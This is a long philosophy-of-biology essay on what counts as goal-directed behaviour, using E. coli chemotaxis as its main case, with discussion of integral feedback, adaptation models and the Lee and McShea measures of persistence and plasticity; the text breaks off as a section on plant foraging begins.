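# Bacteria, Plants and Regenerating Tissues as Tests of What Counts as Goal-Directed

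## Goal-directed behaviour, flexibility and desire

Biologists and philosophers of biology commonly use "goal-directedness" broadly, to mean a tendency to reach or keep an end state despite disturbances and from different starting points. This definition doesn't specify what the system is made of, so living things without brains fall under it with little argument. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a movement called chemotaxis. A plant's roots grow towards water and nutrients. When a planarian, a small freshwater flatworm, is cut in two, each half regrows the parts it has lost.

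Biologists' claims about such cases vary in strength. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach an area with more oxygen. Dennis Bray credited single cells with "knowledge" of their environment, and Anthony Trewavas argues that plants are intelligent and insists that he means it literally. Okasha (2022) discusses all three claims in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) see "collective intelligence" in how the cells of tissues build large-scale form and adapt to novel circumstances. Having an end state, knowing something, being intelligent and wanting something are different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The broad definition also doesn't exclude machines, so anyone who accepts it for a bacterium but rejects it for a trained AI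 system should explain why.

### From feedback to flexibility

The modern form of the definition came out of engineering work during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and how they should be. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth set out the idea in a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943).

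Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ignored an object's internal structure and studied only its inputs and outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relied on examples. A clock runs in an orderly way but moves towards no particular final condition, so on their account it has no purpose of its own, whatever its maker's purpose was. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target does have a purpose of its own.

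The torpedo works by negative feedback. The difference between its heading and the target's position continuously controls its steering, so the signal from the target cancels movements that would otherwise overshoot. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, though not always during the movement. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to correct the strike. They also ranked feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be. They counted both the amoeba and the torpedo as purposeful, and concluded that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms. They found deep differences only in internal structure, such as the use of proteins in organisms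 and metal in machines.

Feedback is a particular kind of mechanism, however, and the philosophers who took up the subject wanted a test of goal-directedness that did not depend on it. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff sought an account that would cover human agents, living systems incapable of intentions and inanimate systems. R. B. Braithwaite had already supplied the idea of plasticity. Behaviour is plastic if it would reach the same end under a range of conditions. Braithwaite made this the mark of goal-directed behaviour in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Kodaj still builds on the idea in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. David Hull later gave a reason not to tie such flexibility to feedback, using an example that Garson retells in *Function and Teleology*. If the kidneys fail to rid the body of excess water, sweating may do so, yet no single feedback loop clearly governs both responses.

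Ernest Nagel, who wrote on the subject from the 1950s to the 1970s, gave the test its best-known form, which has two criteria. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards a goal after a disturbance. Plasticity, in his usage, is the capacity to reach the goal along different paths or from different starting points. His standard illustration is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% without anyone intending it. When it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and when it falls, the muscles release more water into the blood.

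Nagel thought it a mistake to start from intentions. He rejected the view that all talk of goals is based on an analogy with a person who wants something. He considered a tadpole's growth into a frog a clear case of a process with a goal. Even if some part of the tadpole's genetic material represents the adult frog, he saw no useful sense in which that material resembles a desire or a belief.

The result could be called a liberal flexibility criterion, on which any system that pursues a goal flexibly is goal-directed, even if it has no nervous system, does not think and is not alive. The best-known problem with this criterion is that a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl seems to meet it too. This problem led Nagel to add a further condition, and it led Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, to conclude that the whole approach is flawed.

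### Many starting points and many means

Nagel's definition of plasticity covers two abilities. As Bedau reports it, a system is plastic if it can reach its goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions, and Garson's summary likewise lists many starting configurations alongside many mechanisms. A system may have one ability without the other. A torpedo can reach its target from many launch points, but only by steering, so it has no other way to correct its course if its rudder jams.

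The marine biologist E. S. Russell described the other ability in detail in 1945, in a chapter since abridged as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). His best example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached by its base in a tube. When the zoologist H. S. Jennings directed a stream of fine carmine particles at it, *Stentor* at first swallowed some of them. Then it bent to one side, several times if need be. When the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beat of its cilia (the hairs that drive water towards its mouth) and threw them off. If that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. Each time it came out into the same cloud it contracted again, for a little longer, and this went on for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally it tore itself loose and swam off to form a new tube elsewhere. The order varied somewhat between trials.

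Russell thought that something like a practical judgement was at work here. The observations do not seem to require this, since a cell would behave in much the same way if it had several stock responses and some internal change made the milder ones give way as irritation continued. They do show that several quite different kinds of action can bring about one end, relief from the particles.

Tissues can also substitute one process for another. A wound closes partly because the tissue beneath it contracts and partly because skin cells spread across the surface. Russell quotes the surgeon Alexis Carrel, who found that when he prevented either process, the other accelerated and the wound closed along the same curve as before. Animals can also persist without varying what they do. A pair of sparrows rebuilt their nest in Russell's roof gutter each time it was swept away, always in the same place.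 Substitution also has limits. A dung beetle that has lost its hind legs will roll its ball with the middle ones, but without its forelegs it is helpless.

Reaching a goal from varied starting points and reaching it by a different kind of action when the usual one fails are separate abilities and need separate names. The first can still be called plasticity, and the second can be called means-variability. The distinction matters when comparing organisms with each other or with machines, because a system that can reach its goal from many starting points may do nothing when its one method stops working.

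### The broad and the narrow sense

"Goal-directed" has a second meaning, and much of the disagreement about bacteria and plants comes from mixing the two. In animal psychology, as Okasha explains, goal-directed behaviour stems from a mental representation of the goal, from states at least resembling beliefs and desires. For Mayr and Nagel, an insect that flies towards a light is goal-directed, but for psychologists it is the standard example of behaviour that isn't, because the insect is acting on a fixed instinct.

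Anthony Dickinson proposes two criteria for goal-directed behaviour in the narrow sense. First, the action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, which psychologists test by changing the outcome's value. Second, it must be sensitive to the causal link between act and outcome, so that the animal can learn when food that used to follow one action starts to follow another. Dickinson thinks rats meet both criteria. Okasha finds the causal criterion too strict because an animal might act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn about such causal links. He prefers a vaguer standard, which counts behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without mental representation. Applying even this standard takes care. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight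 of it on the way, and appear to scan the terrain first as though planning a route. But experiments found that they follow a rule of thumb, turning at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view.

Okasha is among the critics of the broad sense. He points out that biologists rarely use the term and that the processes philosophers put under it have little in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its home stream. People also tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, so perhaps all these processes share is that they look purposeful to human observers. Behaviour alone often does not determine what the goal is, or whether there is one, as when a salmon swims for a stream that has dried up. Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes form a real kind only if they share some internal feature.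 His best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end state and helps to bring it about.

One can accept most of this and still find the broad sense useful. It may not mark out a natural kind, but experimenters can test whether a system returns to a given state after a disturbance, and the result does not depend on anyone's impressions. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He argued that changing the light artificially can establish that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them constant. Okasha suspects that the benefit of the movement is escape from predators, whose presence merely happens to correlate with light. The same difference between the state a system restores and the advantage for which the behaviour was selected is likely to appear in bacteria and roots,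 and it counts against inferring a creature's goals directly from its biological needs.

### Basal cognition

Over the last decade or so, the boldest claims about organisms without brains have come from basal cognition, a research programme that studies memory, decision-making and problem-solving in such organisms and in cells. Its premise, as given in *Reframing cognition* (2021), is fairly modest. Learning how organisms on the lower branches of the evolutionary tree become familiar with their surroundings, value them and exploit them should help to explain how later organisms, including humans, do similar things. Researchers treat cognition as a toolkit of evolved capacities, including perception, memory, learning, anticipation, decision-making and valence (the capacity to treat things as good or bad). They drew up the list from capacities already reported in bacteria.

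Those who attribute cognition to organisms without nervous systems rely on two arguments. The first is that all organisms face changing and dangerous surroundings and benefit from detecting and storing information about them, so it is odd to reserve the word "cognition" for the recently evolved minority that have nervous systems. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of work on a slime mould, begins from this point. The second argument starts from a definition that psychologists already accept. Sara Shettleworth defined cognition in animals as the mechanisms by which they "acquire, process, store, and act on information from the environment", and *The cognitive cell* applies a slightly modified version to microbes.

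Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, sort sceptics of basal cognition into three camps. Loy and colleagues say there is no irrefutable evidence that "learning" in brainless organisms is anything like the learning that cognitive scientists study, an objection that more experiments could in principle settle. Figdor objects that the same mathematical models of feedback control may fit a bacterium and an animal without showing how their behaviours are related, by descent or in concept. Adams holds that cognition by definition requires mental states with a special representational format, so he considers the search for it in bacteria confused from the outset, and no experimental result could change his mind.

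Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims offer a qualified defence of the programme. They compare it with evolutionary developmental biology, which prospered without an agreed definition of "development", and expect the search for shared mechanisms to become ordinary science in a similar way. They also think some of the programme's advocates are wrong to promise a paradigm shift. None of the three objections undermines the claim that a bacterium is goal-directed in the broad sense, but Figdor's is a reason for some caution about going further, since a thermostat also fits a model of feedback control.

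### From goals to wants

Whether any of these organisms wants something depends on what wanting is. On the most widely held view, the action-based theory, wanting is essentially a disposition to act. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but a person can want a mango without trying to get one if the shop is too far away, so the theory is about dispositions to act, not actual attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins its discussion of the theory with a simple version, in which an organism desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to act so as to bring about *p*. Desire usually comes with a felt urge, pleasure in the thought of the thing and attention that keeps returning to it, but on this theory these are not part of the desire.

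Taken literally, the simple theory of desire implies that *E. coli* has a desire. The bacterium is an organism, and wherever it is placed in a gradient of a chemical that attracts it, it tends to move towards the higher concentration. It is therefore disposed to behave in a way that brings it to where the chemical is more plentiful, which is all the theory requires. The root and the flatworm also qualify, if growing counts as acting.

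To reply that swimming up a gradient is mere movement and not action, one needs an account of action that does not already mention desire. The most common way to distinguish the two is by whether the agent wanted something by moving, but then the theory would be explaining desire in terms of desire.

The standard objection to the simple theory is that it treats mere tics as desired. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, but nobody supposes that she wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version, defended by Michael Smith, on which an organism desires *p* when it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring about *p*. On this version, a bacterium has desires only if it has beliefs about where swimming will take it, so the dispute over basal cognition matters here: Bray's "knowledge" would have to amount to belief.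 This version has counterexamples too. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way, even though he does not want to double fault.

Flexibility suggests another way to exclude the tic. Someone whose stutter disappears when she sings does not look for another way to bring it back, so the stutter lacks the persistence and varied means of a real pursuit. Adding a requirement of flexible pursuit to the simple theory would exclude the stutter but not the bacterium, which gets back on course after a disturbance. The simple theory excludes machines only through the word "organism", and it contains no argument for that restriction.

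Bacteria, roots and flatworms make good test cases for theories of desire. A woman who wants tea is disposed to make some, but she also has beliefs about kettles, feels a lack and keeps thinking about tea. Nearly every theory agrees that she has a desire, so her case cannot show which of these features matters. A bacterium is also disposed to act in certain ways, but nobody has established that it has beliefs, feelings or recurring thoughts.

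## How a bacterium follows a chemical gradient

Biologists understand the mechanism of goal-directed movement better in *E. coli* than in almost any other organism. They have identified the proteins that carry a signal from outside the cell to the motors that move it, and a few equations describe how those proteins interact. Biologists can therefore identify the state that the mechanism restores after a disturbance and compare it with food, which people usually take to be the bacterium's goal.

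### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell swims by turning its flagella, long filaments with a motor at the base of each. While the motors turn counter-clockwise, the cell runs, moving forwards in a fairly straight line for about a second. At an unpredictable moment, a few of the motors switch to clockwise, the flagella fly apart and the cell tumbles, turning erratically for about a tenth of a second. When the motors switch back, the cell sets off in a new, random direction. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of the Biocircuits course notes, gives these timings.

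The cell can change how often it tumbles, but it cannot steer, and each tumble sends it off in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises as the cell swims, it tumbles less often, so runs up the gradient tend to last longer than runs down it. Over many runs, the cell drifts up the gradient. It is too small to compare the concentration at two separate points, so it responds to how the concentration changes over time as it swims.

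This method works only if the cell tumbles at a moderate rate when nothing is changing. If the rate depended only on the amount of attractant around the cell, the cell would hardly ever tumble in rich surroundings and would tumble often in poor ones, whichever way it was heading, so its runs would not be longer in the direction of the gradient. *E. coli* can follow gradients against background concentrations that span five orders of magnitude because of exact adaptation, in which the tumbling rate returns to its previous value after the background changes. Human eyes adapt similarly when a person walks indoors from bright sunlight and the room looks dim at first, then normal after some minutes.

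### From the receptor to the motor

The signal starts at receptors, proteins that bind particular molecules outside the cell. Each receptor forms a complex with CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins). CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself and then passes it to a smaller protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached can bind to a motor and make it turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. When an attractant binds to the receptor, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less.

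After this quick response, a slower process brings the tumbling rate back to normal. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors, and another called CheB removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more active its CheA tends to be. CheA also attaches phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB work faster. So when an attractant suppresses CheA, CheB slows down while CheR continues as before. Methyl groups accumulate, and CheA's activity recovers over minutes after a large change. The cell then tumbles as often as it did at the start, although it is surrounded by more attractant and its receptors carry more methyl groups.

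The number of methyl groups therefore works as a short-term memory. It reflects the concentration the cell met recently, and the present concentration has an effect only to the extent that it differs from that earlier one. New conditions soon overwrite this memory, so it is much more limited than the lasting changes that some researchers report as learning in other single cells.

### A toy model of adaptation

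Methylation moves activity in the right direction, but this does not explain why activity should return to exactly its earlier level and not merely to somewhere near it. A very small model shows how it can. Let *a* be the activity of the receptor complexes, *m* their level of methylation and *L* the amount of attractant, all in arbitrary units. Attractant lowers activity and methylation raises it, so

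a = m − L.

Methylation rises when activity is below a fixed level a₀, and falls when activity is above it:

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a),

where *k* sets the speed. Take a₀ = 1 and start the cell at rest with L = 1 and m = 2, so that a = 1. Now raise *L* by 0.5 and leave it there. Activity drops at once to 0.5, because *m* has had no time to change. From then on *L* is constant, so *a* changes at the same rate as *m*, and the gap between *a* and a₀ shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. The solution is a = 1 − 0.5e^(−kt). With time measured in units of 1/k, the return goes like this:

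| Time since the rise | Methylation *m* | Activity *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.316 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 2.432 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 2.475 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 2.497 | 0.997 |

By the end, *m* has risen by exactly 0.5, the same amount as the attractant, and activity is back at 1. Methylation keeps rising as long as activity is below 1, so it settles only when the error, the gap between activity and 1, is zero. The model does this without measuring how much attractant was added. Engineers call this integral feedback because the correction is proportional to the integral of the error, its total over time.

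Negative feedback can also respond to the present size of an error (proportional control) or to how fast the error is changing (derivative control), but neither removes an error completely (Quanta Magazine, 2019). In the toy model, suppose that methylation did not accumulate but stood at its old value plus four times the present error. After the same rise in *L*, activity would settle at 0.9 instead of 1. The remaining error of 0.1 would produce only 0.4 of extra methylation, leaving 0.1 of the rise uncorrected. A stronger response would shrink the remaining error but never bring it to zero, because the extra methylation exists only while there is an error to produce it.

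Of the model's two constants, *k* affects only how fast activity returns, and a₀ sets the level it returns to. Both the level and the return time can take almost any value, and activity will still return exactly to where it was before the attractant arrived.

### Whether real cells work this way

A mechanism can also produce exact adaptation by luck or by very careful design. Early models of *E. coli* assumed that reaction rates were balanced so precisely that their effects cancelled. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, doubted this because small differences between cells would upset the balance. They looked for a network arrangement that would produce exact adaptation without such precise balancing.

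Their arrangement rests on two assumptions. CheR works at saturation, which means that it has more receptors to work on than it can handle and so adds methyl groups at a constant rate. This has some support from counts of the molecules, since there is only about one CheR for every twenty signalling complexes. CheB, on the other hand, removes methyl groups only from receptors that are active. In the simplest version of the model, then, the level of methylation changes at the rate

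V_R − V_B × A/(K + A),

where *A* is activity, V_R and V_B are the maximum speeds of CheR and CheB, and *K* is a constant describing how readily CheB acts on active receptors. When the two terms balance, activity equals K × V_R/(V_B − V_R). The concentration of attractant does not appear in this expression, so it cannot affect the resting activity. Close to the resting point the equation reduces to the one in the toy model, with this quantity as a₀. The second assumption matters a great deal. If CheB also worked on inactive receptors, whose number depends on the attractant, the attractant would come back into the equation, and the cell could adapt exactly only if the enzyme concentrations happened to be right for the particular change it had met.

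The level at which activity settles does depend on the amounts of the two enzymes. If V_B is 10 and V_R is 2, for example, activity settles at a quarter of *K*, and in a cell with 50% more CheR, it settles at about 0.43 of *K*. Each cell would return to its own level.

Barkai and Leibler tested the idea with a fuller computer model, in which receptors could carry several methyl groups. They generated more than 6,000 variants by randomly altering its rates and concentrations. When they doubled or halved every parameter at once, over 80% of the variants came within 15% of perfect adaptation. They could change most of the rate constants singly by several orders of magnitude without much effect on the precision of adaptation. The time adaptation took, about ten minutes in the original version, varied widely. The model also accounted for an existing observation that genetically identical bacteria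 differ in how often they tumble and how long they take to adapt, and that these two quantities vary together, but that all the bacteria have the same ability to adapt.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then tested this model result in living cells. They engineered bacteria so that an added chemical controlled how much CheR the cells made, filmed them before and after a saturating dose of attractant, and recorded how often they tumbled, how long they took to adapt and how exactly they returned to their earlier rate. Steady-state behaviour and adaptation time varied strongly with the amounts of protein, but the precision of adaptation did not, as the model predicts. This does not show directly that CheB ignores inactive receptors, and Alon and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent with the proposed mechanism. The results do rule out that precise adaptation depends on finely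 balanced protein amounts, at least for the proteins they varied. This tolerance is useful to a bacterium because cells differ by chance in how much of each protein they make, and these differences tend to last for a cell's whole generation (Keegstra et al., 2017).

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model. They also argued that any system that adapts perfectly and robustly must have some form of it. John Doyle, a control theorist and co-author of the paper, told Quanta Magazine that the proof is an old theorem in his field. A finely balanced system could adapt perfectly without integral control, but only until something disturbed the balance. If the argument is right, anyone who observes robust and exact adaptation in a cell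 can infer something about its internal organisation from its behaviour alone, which is unusual because behaviour is often consistent with several mechanisms.

### Comparing the present with the recent past

The circuit restores a₀ when the concentration outside the cell is constant, but a cell swimming up a gradient meets a rising concentration. Suppose that *L* in the toy model rises steadily by 0.1 per unit of time. Activity falls until methylation is rising just as fast, which happens when *a* is 0.9, and stays there until *L* stops rising. The drop in activity depends on how fast the attractant is increasing, not on how much is already there. If *L* falls at the same speed, activity settles at 1.1, and the cell tumbles more often than usual.

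Methylation in this example always lags behind the attractant by one unit of time. Once the system has settled, *m* minus a₀ equals the value of *L* one unit earlier, so the shortfall in activity equals the current concentration minus that earlier one. The cell thus compares the present with the past by storing the old concentration as a number of methyl groups and subtracting it from the current one at the receptor.

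*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the same property in engineering terms. An integral feedback loop acts as a differentiator, whose output follows the rate of change of its input, combined with a filter that smooths out rapid fluctuations. More CheR speeds up adaptation, which shortens the memory. A short memory keeps the comparison up to date but averages out less of the random noise in the signal, so a cell does best with a memory of intermediate length. On this view, exact adaptation results from sensing change, and we need not suppose that a steady tumbling rate benefits the cell for its own sake.

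Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a cell's activity is guaranteed to return to its resting level if its input stays constant, but a moving cell changes its own input, because its direction determines what it meets next. Its activity may therefore be some way from the resting level while it navigates, and is away from that level when the cell is climbing the gradient well.

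### Attractants that are not food

*E. coli* swims towards methylaspartate (MeAsp), a chemical that it cannot metabolise. MeAsp resembles the amino acid aspartate, and researchers often use it to study chemotaxis. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not use, and that mutants unable to metabolise galactose, a sugar, still swam towards it. Some chemicals that the cells metabolised readily did not attract them. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, through specialised receptors, rather than some benefit from consuming them.

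Bacteria are therefore attracted to some things that are not food and indifferent to some things that are. Later work finds at best a loose connection between attraction and food value. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* reproduces a graph from a 2022 review by Keegstra and colleagues that plots how strongly various compounds attract bacteria against how much they speed up growth, and the relation is very noisy. The same paper summarises what the main receptors of *E. coli* respond to. Aspartate, serine, ribose, galactose and maltose attract the cell. Metal ions repel it, and so does leucine, even though bacteria can build proteins from this amino acid. Oxygen both attracts and repels the cell.

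Metabolism does play a part in some cases. The receptors that respond to oxygen are generally thought to do so through changes in the cell's own energy metabolism, so the signal depends on how the cell is using oxygen as well as on its presence. Bacteria can also create a gradient by consuming the attractant. A dense population depletes the attractant around it, and the cells then follow the gradient outwards into territory they have not yet depleted. The 2022 review includes expansion into new environments among the functions of chemotaxis, along with finding food. Neither fact supports the claim that the cell seeks nourishment as such. A cell climbs a gradient made by its own population by the same method it would use on any other gradient.

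### Which goal the bacterium has

A chemotactic bacterium's goal could be at least three things: the resting level of activity, a higher concentration of certain chemicals, or food.

The resting level, a₀, is the only one of the three that the circuit has been shown to restore precisely, so the receptor system is directed towards a₀ in the broad sense of goal-directedness. But a₀ cannot be the goal of swimming, because methylation returns activity to a₀ whether or not the cell moves. Even a cell stuck to a glass slide adapts. Swimming up a gradient keeps activity away from a₀ for as long as the cell keeps climbing.

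Two feedback loops are involved. Inside the cell, activity changes methylation, which in turn changes activity, and the set point is an activity level. The other loop runs through the environment. Movement changes the concentration around the cell, the concentration changes activity, and activity changes how soon the cell tumbles. This outer loop has no set point in the usual sense, because no particular concentration within the range the cell's receptors can detect makes it stop climbing the gradient. The loop does give the cell a direction, and in practice cells collect around the peak. If goal-directed behaviour requires an end state, being near the peak is the best candidate. Oxygen is a partial exception. It attracts the bacterium at some levels and repels it at others, so cells tend to gather at an intermediate concentration, and Mayr's description of the goal as an area with more oxygen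 holds only below that concentration.

Someone who thinks the bacterium's goal is food can reply that MeAsp is a decoy. A bacterium in a channel of MeAsp would then be pursuing food and failing, like a duck that lands beside a wooden duck while looking for company. The reply is coherent, but it needs some fact about the bacterium that makes food the goal and attractant the means. The duck's behaviour can provide such a fact, since it will presumably leave when the decoy fails to respond. The chemotaxis circuit described above has no part that registers whether a molecule was of any use once the cell reached it. The evidence would have to come from somewhere else, most obviously evolution, since the receptors probably spread because the chemicals they bind were often useful to reach. But that history explains why bacteria have the goal they have, and it doesn't show that the goal is food rather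 than attractant. Larry Wright's plankton raised the same problem, and the same answer seems right in both cases. The behaviour fixes the goal as a higher concentration of whatever binds the receptors, and nourishment is the usual benefit of getting there.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* adds the difficulty that a bacterium usually has to respond to several attractants and repellents at once. It counts organisms as agents when they weigh competing goals and settle the conflict themselves, in a way that natural selection has not already decided for them. Following one gradient would not be enough, because a rule shaped by selection can explain it, much as a robot lawnmower's design explains its path. The paper cites evidence that bacteria pause when signals conflict, and treats this as a sign that the goals are in balance. It leaves open whether selection has already determined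 how the cell resolves the conflict.

The circuit provides a fairly simple explanation of how a bacterium weighs one chemical against another. Different receptors sit together in arrays, influence one another's output, and all affect CheA. To a first approximation, two attractants would both lower CheA's activity and a repellent would raise it, so the tumbling rate depends on the sum of these effects. On that account, a bacterium between an attractant and a repellent responds to a single quantity that both chemicals affect, rather than choosing between two goals. Whether this account is complete depends on how much the arrays vary between individual cells, and the paper is right that biologists still have to find this out. Even a complete account of this kind would not settle whether bacteria are agents. Fulda, for one, holds that they are agents without desires.

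### Measuring persistence and plasticity

To measure how goal-directed a bacterium is, a researcher must first choose a goal, because movement counts as progress only towards something. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, take the goal as given and measure how persistently and directly a system approaches it. They don't offer a test, such as a minimum score, for whether the system is goal-directed at all.

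Their measure of persistence compares the share of movements towards the goal with the share that chance would produce:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R).

Here *N* is the total number of moves, *G* the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and *R* the probability that a randomly moving system would move closer from the same position. A system that moves at random scores 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1. On an open line *R* is one half. At the edge of a board *R* is different because some moves are impossible. On a square grid, for example, a counter on the edge may have only three possible moves, one of which brings it closer to the goal, so *R* is one third. Correcting for *R* keeps the effect of a wall from being counted as persistence.

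For plasticity they plot the length of the path that a system takes against its starting distance from the goal, and fit a straight line. Then

Q = 1/slope.

A system that always goes straight to the goal travels one extra unit for each extra unit of starting distance, so its slope is 1 and its *Q* is 1. A system that travels five extra units for each extra unit of starting distance has a slope of 5 and a *Q* of 0.2. Lee and McShea chose this comparison partly because merely reaching the goal is too easy a test, since even a random walk on an unbounded line or plane eventually reaches it.

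Lee and McShea applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of the attractant MeAsp. They logged each cell's position along the channel every half second, discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, and divided the channel into bands to calculate *P* at different concentrations. In most of the channel *P* was about 0.04. The bands in that stretch contain about 234,000 half-second moves in total, of which 52% went up the gradient and 48% went down. *P* was close to zero at the end with the most attractant and rose to about 0.16 at the other end, but Lee and McShea attribute both results to the filtering, which lost tracks that ran off the edge.

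A bias of 52 to 48 is small, but it is about what the mechanism should produce. Tumbles send cells up and down the gradient equally often, so the bias comes only from how long the cells keep going. Ignoring the tumbles themselves, the ratio corresponds to upward runs that last about 8% longer than downward ones. *P* also depends heavily on the length of a move. If successive half-second moves were independent, cells with the same bias would be higher up the gradient after fifty seconds about 65% of the time, giving a *P* of roughly 0.3. Over twenty minutes, nearly all of them would have climbed. The *P* of 0.04 therefore measures a bacterium's progress over half a second and is a poor guide to whether it eventually climbs the gradient.

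To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew a line across the channel, treated it as the goal, and measured the paths of cells that started up to 100 units away on the low side and reached it. With the line at position 300, the slope was 1.40 and *Q* was 0.714. With the line at position 100, where there was more attractant, the slope was 1.99 and *Q* was 0.502. They chose the first position arbitrarily, and nothing in the cells' behaviour marks either line as a destination.

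They also tested one person, who had to find a heat source hidden beneath a metal plate marked with a 17 by 9 grid by moving one finger from point to point, starting from the centre. Over 40 runs, with the source in a new place each time, *P* ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances. Close to the source, for instance, 89 of 136 moves were good, compared with about 38% expected by chance, which makes *P* 0.44. Persistence was much higher within about four grid units (ten centimetres) of the source, the farthest the subject could feel the heat on average. Further out he had no heat to guide him, but his search was not quite random because he could see where he had not yet been. The slope for plasticity was 5.67, so *Q* was 0.176.

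On these numbers the person was more persistent than the bacterium and much less plastic, but Lee and McShea do not draw that conclusion. They argue that goal-directedness, like fitness, belongs to an organism in an environment, and here both the organism and the environment differed. The bacteria could detect a gradient throughout the channel, while the person had nothing to guide them over most of the plate. A fair comparison would need two tasks that were alike in the respects that matter to each species, and it is hard to say what those would be. Moves were also defined differently, and half a second of swimming is not comparable to one step on a grid.

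They conclude that persistence and plasticity seem to be partly independent components of goal-directedness, because the bacterium had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. The bacterial data may not support this. Lee and McShea calculated *Q* only from the small subset of cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. They acknowledge that this favours short paths, but expect little bias in the slope because they used the median path for each starting distance, and medians are insensitive to outliers. However, a median protects against a few extreme values and does not correct for long paths that are missing from the data.

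A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. A cell that moves up the gradient 52% of the time and down 48% of the time gains on average 0.04 of a step for each step it takes, so it needs about 25 steps to get one step closer to the goal. If steps are of equal size, the slope should therefore be around 25 and *Q* around 0.04, the same as *P*. Lee and McShea found slopes of 1.4 and 2. Medians fall below averages when a few paths are very long, which accounts for part of the difference but probably not most of it. More likely, the sample consisted of cells that happened to swim almost straight to the line. The human data fit this explanation. Every human run ended at the heat source, so there was no such selection, and 62% of the 917 recorded moves were good. That is a net gain of 0.23 per move before any correction for the edges, fairly close to the *Q* of 0.176. *P* and *Q* can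 still differ in principle, for example when someone dawdles and then makes a few long strides in the right direction, but the bacterial figures are weak evidence that they do.

High scores on both measures would not be enough to make something goal-directed. A marble sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl moves towards the lowest point at every moment, so it would score close to 1 on both, far above *E. coli*. Nagel's further condition addresses this old problem of the ball in the bowl. He required a goal-directed system to have several parts that respond to one another, so that a change in some brings about compensating changes in others. The bacterium meets this condition, since a change in how much attractant its receptors bind leads to an offsetting change in how many methyl groups they carry. The marble has no such parts, a difference that measures of movement alone cannot detect.

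*Q* doesn't measure means-variability either. It compares the lengths of paths from different starting distances, and every path in the sample came from the same method of running and tumbling. A system with only one method could score a perfect 1, while a system with a dozen slow methods could score badly. *E. coli* can detect a fair number of chemicals, but it has essentially one way of responding to them, which is to change how often it tumbles. *Stentor* can switch to a different response when one fails, but an *E. coli* cell whose CheY no longer works cannot tumble when it should and has no other way of getting up the gradient.

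## How plants forage for light, nutrients and support

Plants pursue light, water and nutrients mostly by growing towards them, since they cannot swim up a gradient as *E. coli* can. Growth is slow and largely permanent, so a root cannot back out of poor soil, although the plant can put its later growth elsewhere. A plant also has many growing tips, each in slightly different surroundings. An *E. coli* cell moves in one direction at a time, but a pea can extend one root while another barely grows. This raises the question, which hardly arises for a single bacterium, of whether the whole plant is pursuing a goal or each tip is pursuing its own.

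### How growth follows a signal

Plants bend by growing faster on one side than on the other. When light falls on one side of a young shoot, receptor proteins near the tip detect the difference, and the growth hormone auxin moves to the shaded side. Cells there lengthen faster, and the shoot bends towards the light. In roots, auxin slows growth instead. If a root is lying on its side, dense starch grains sink to the bottom of certain cells in its cap, auxin collects along the lower side, and the root turns downwards. Both responses restore a direction of growth after a disturbance and can take place within a single shoot or root.

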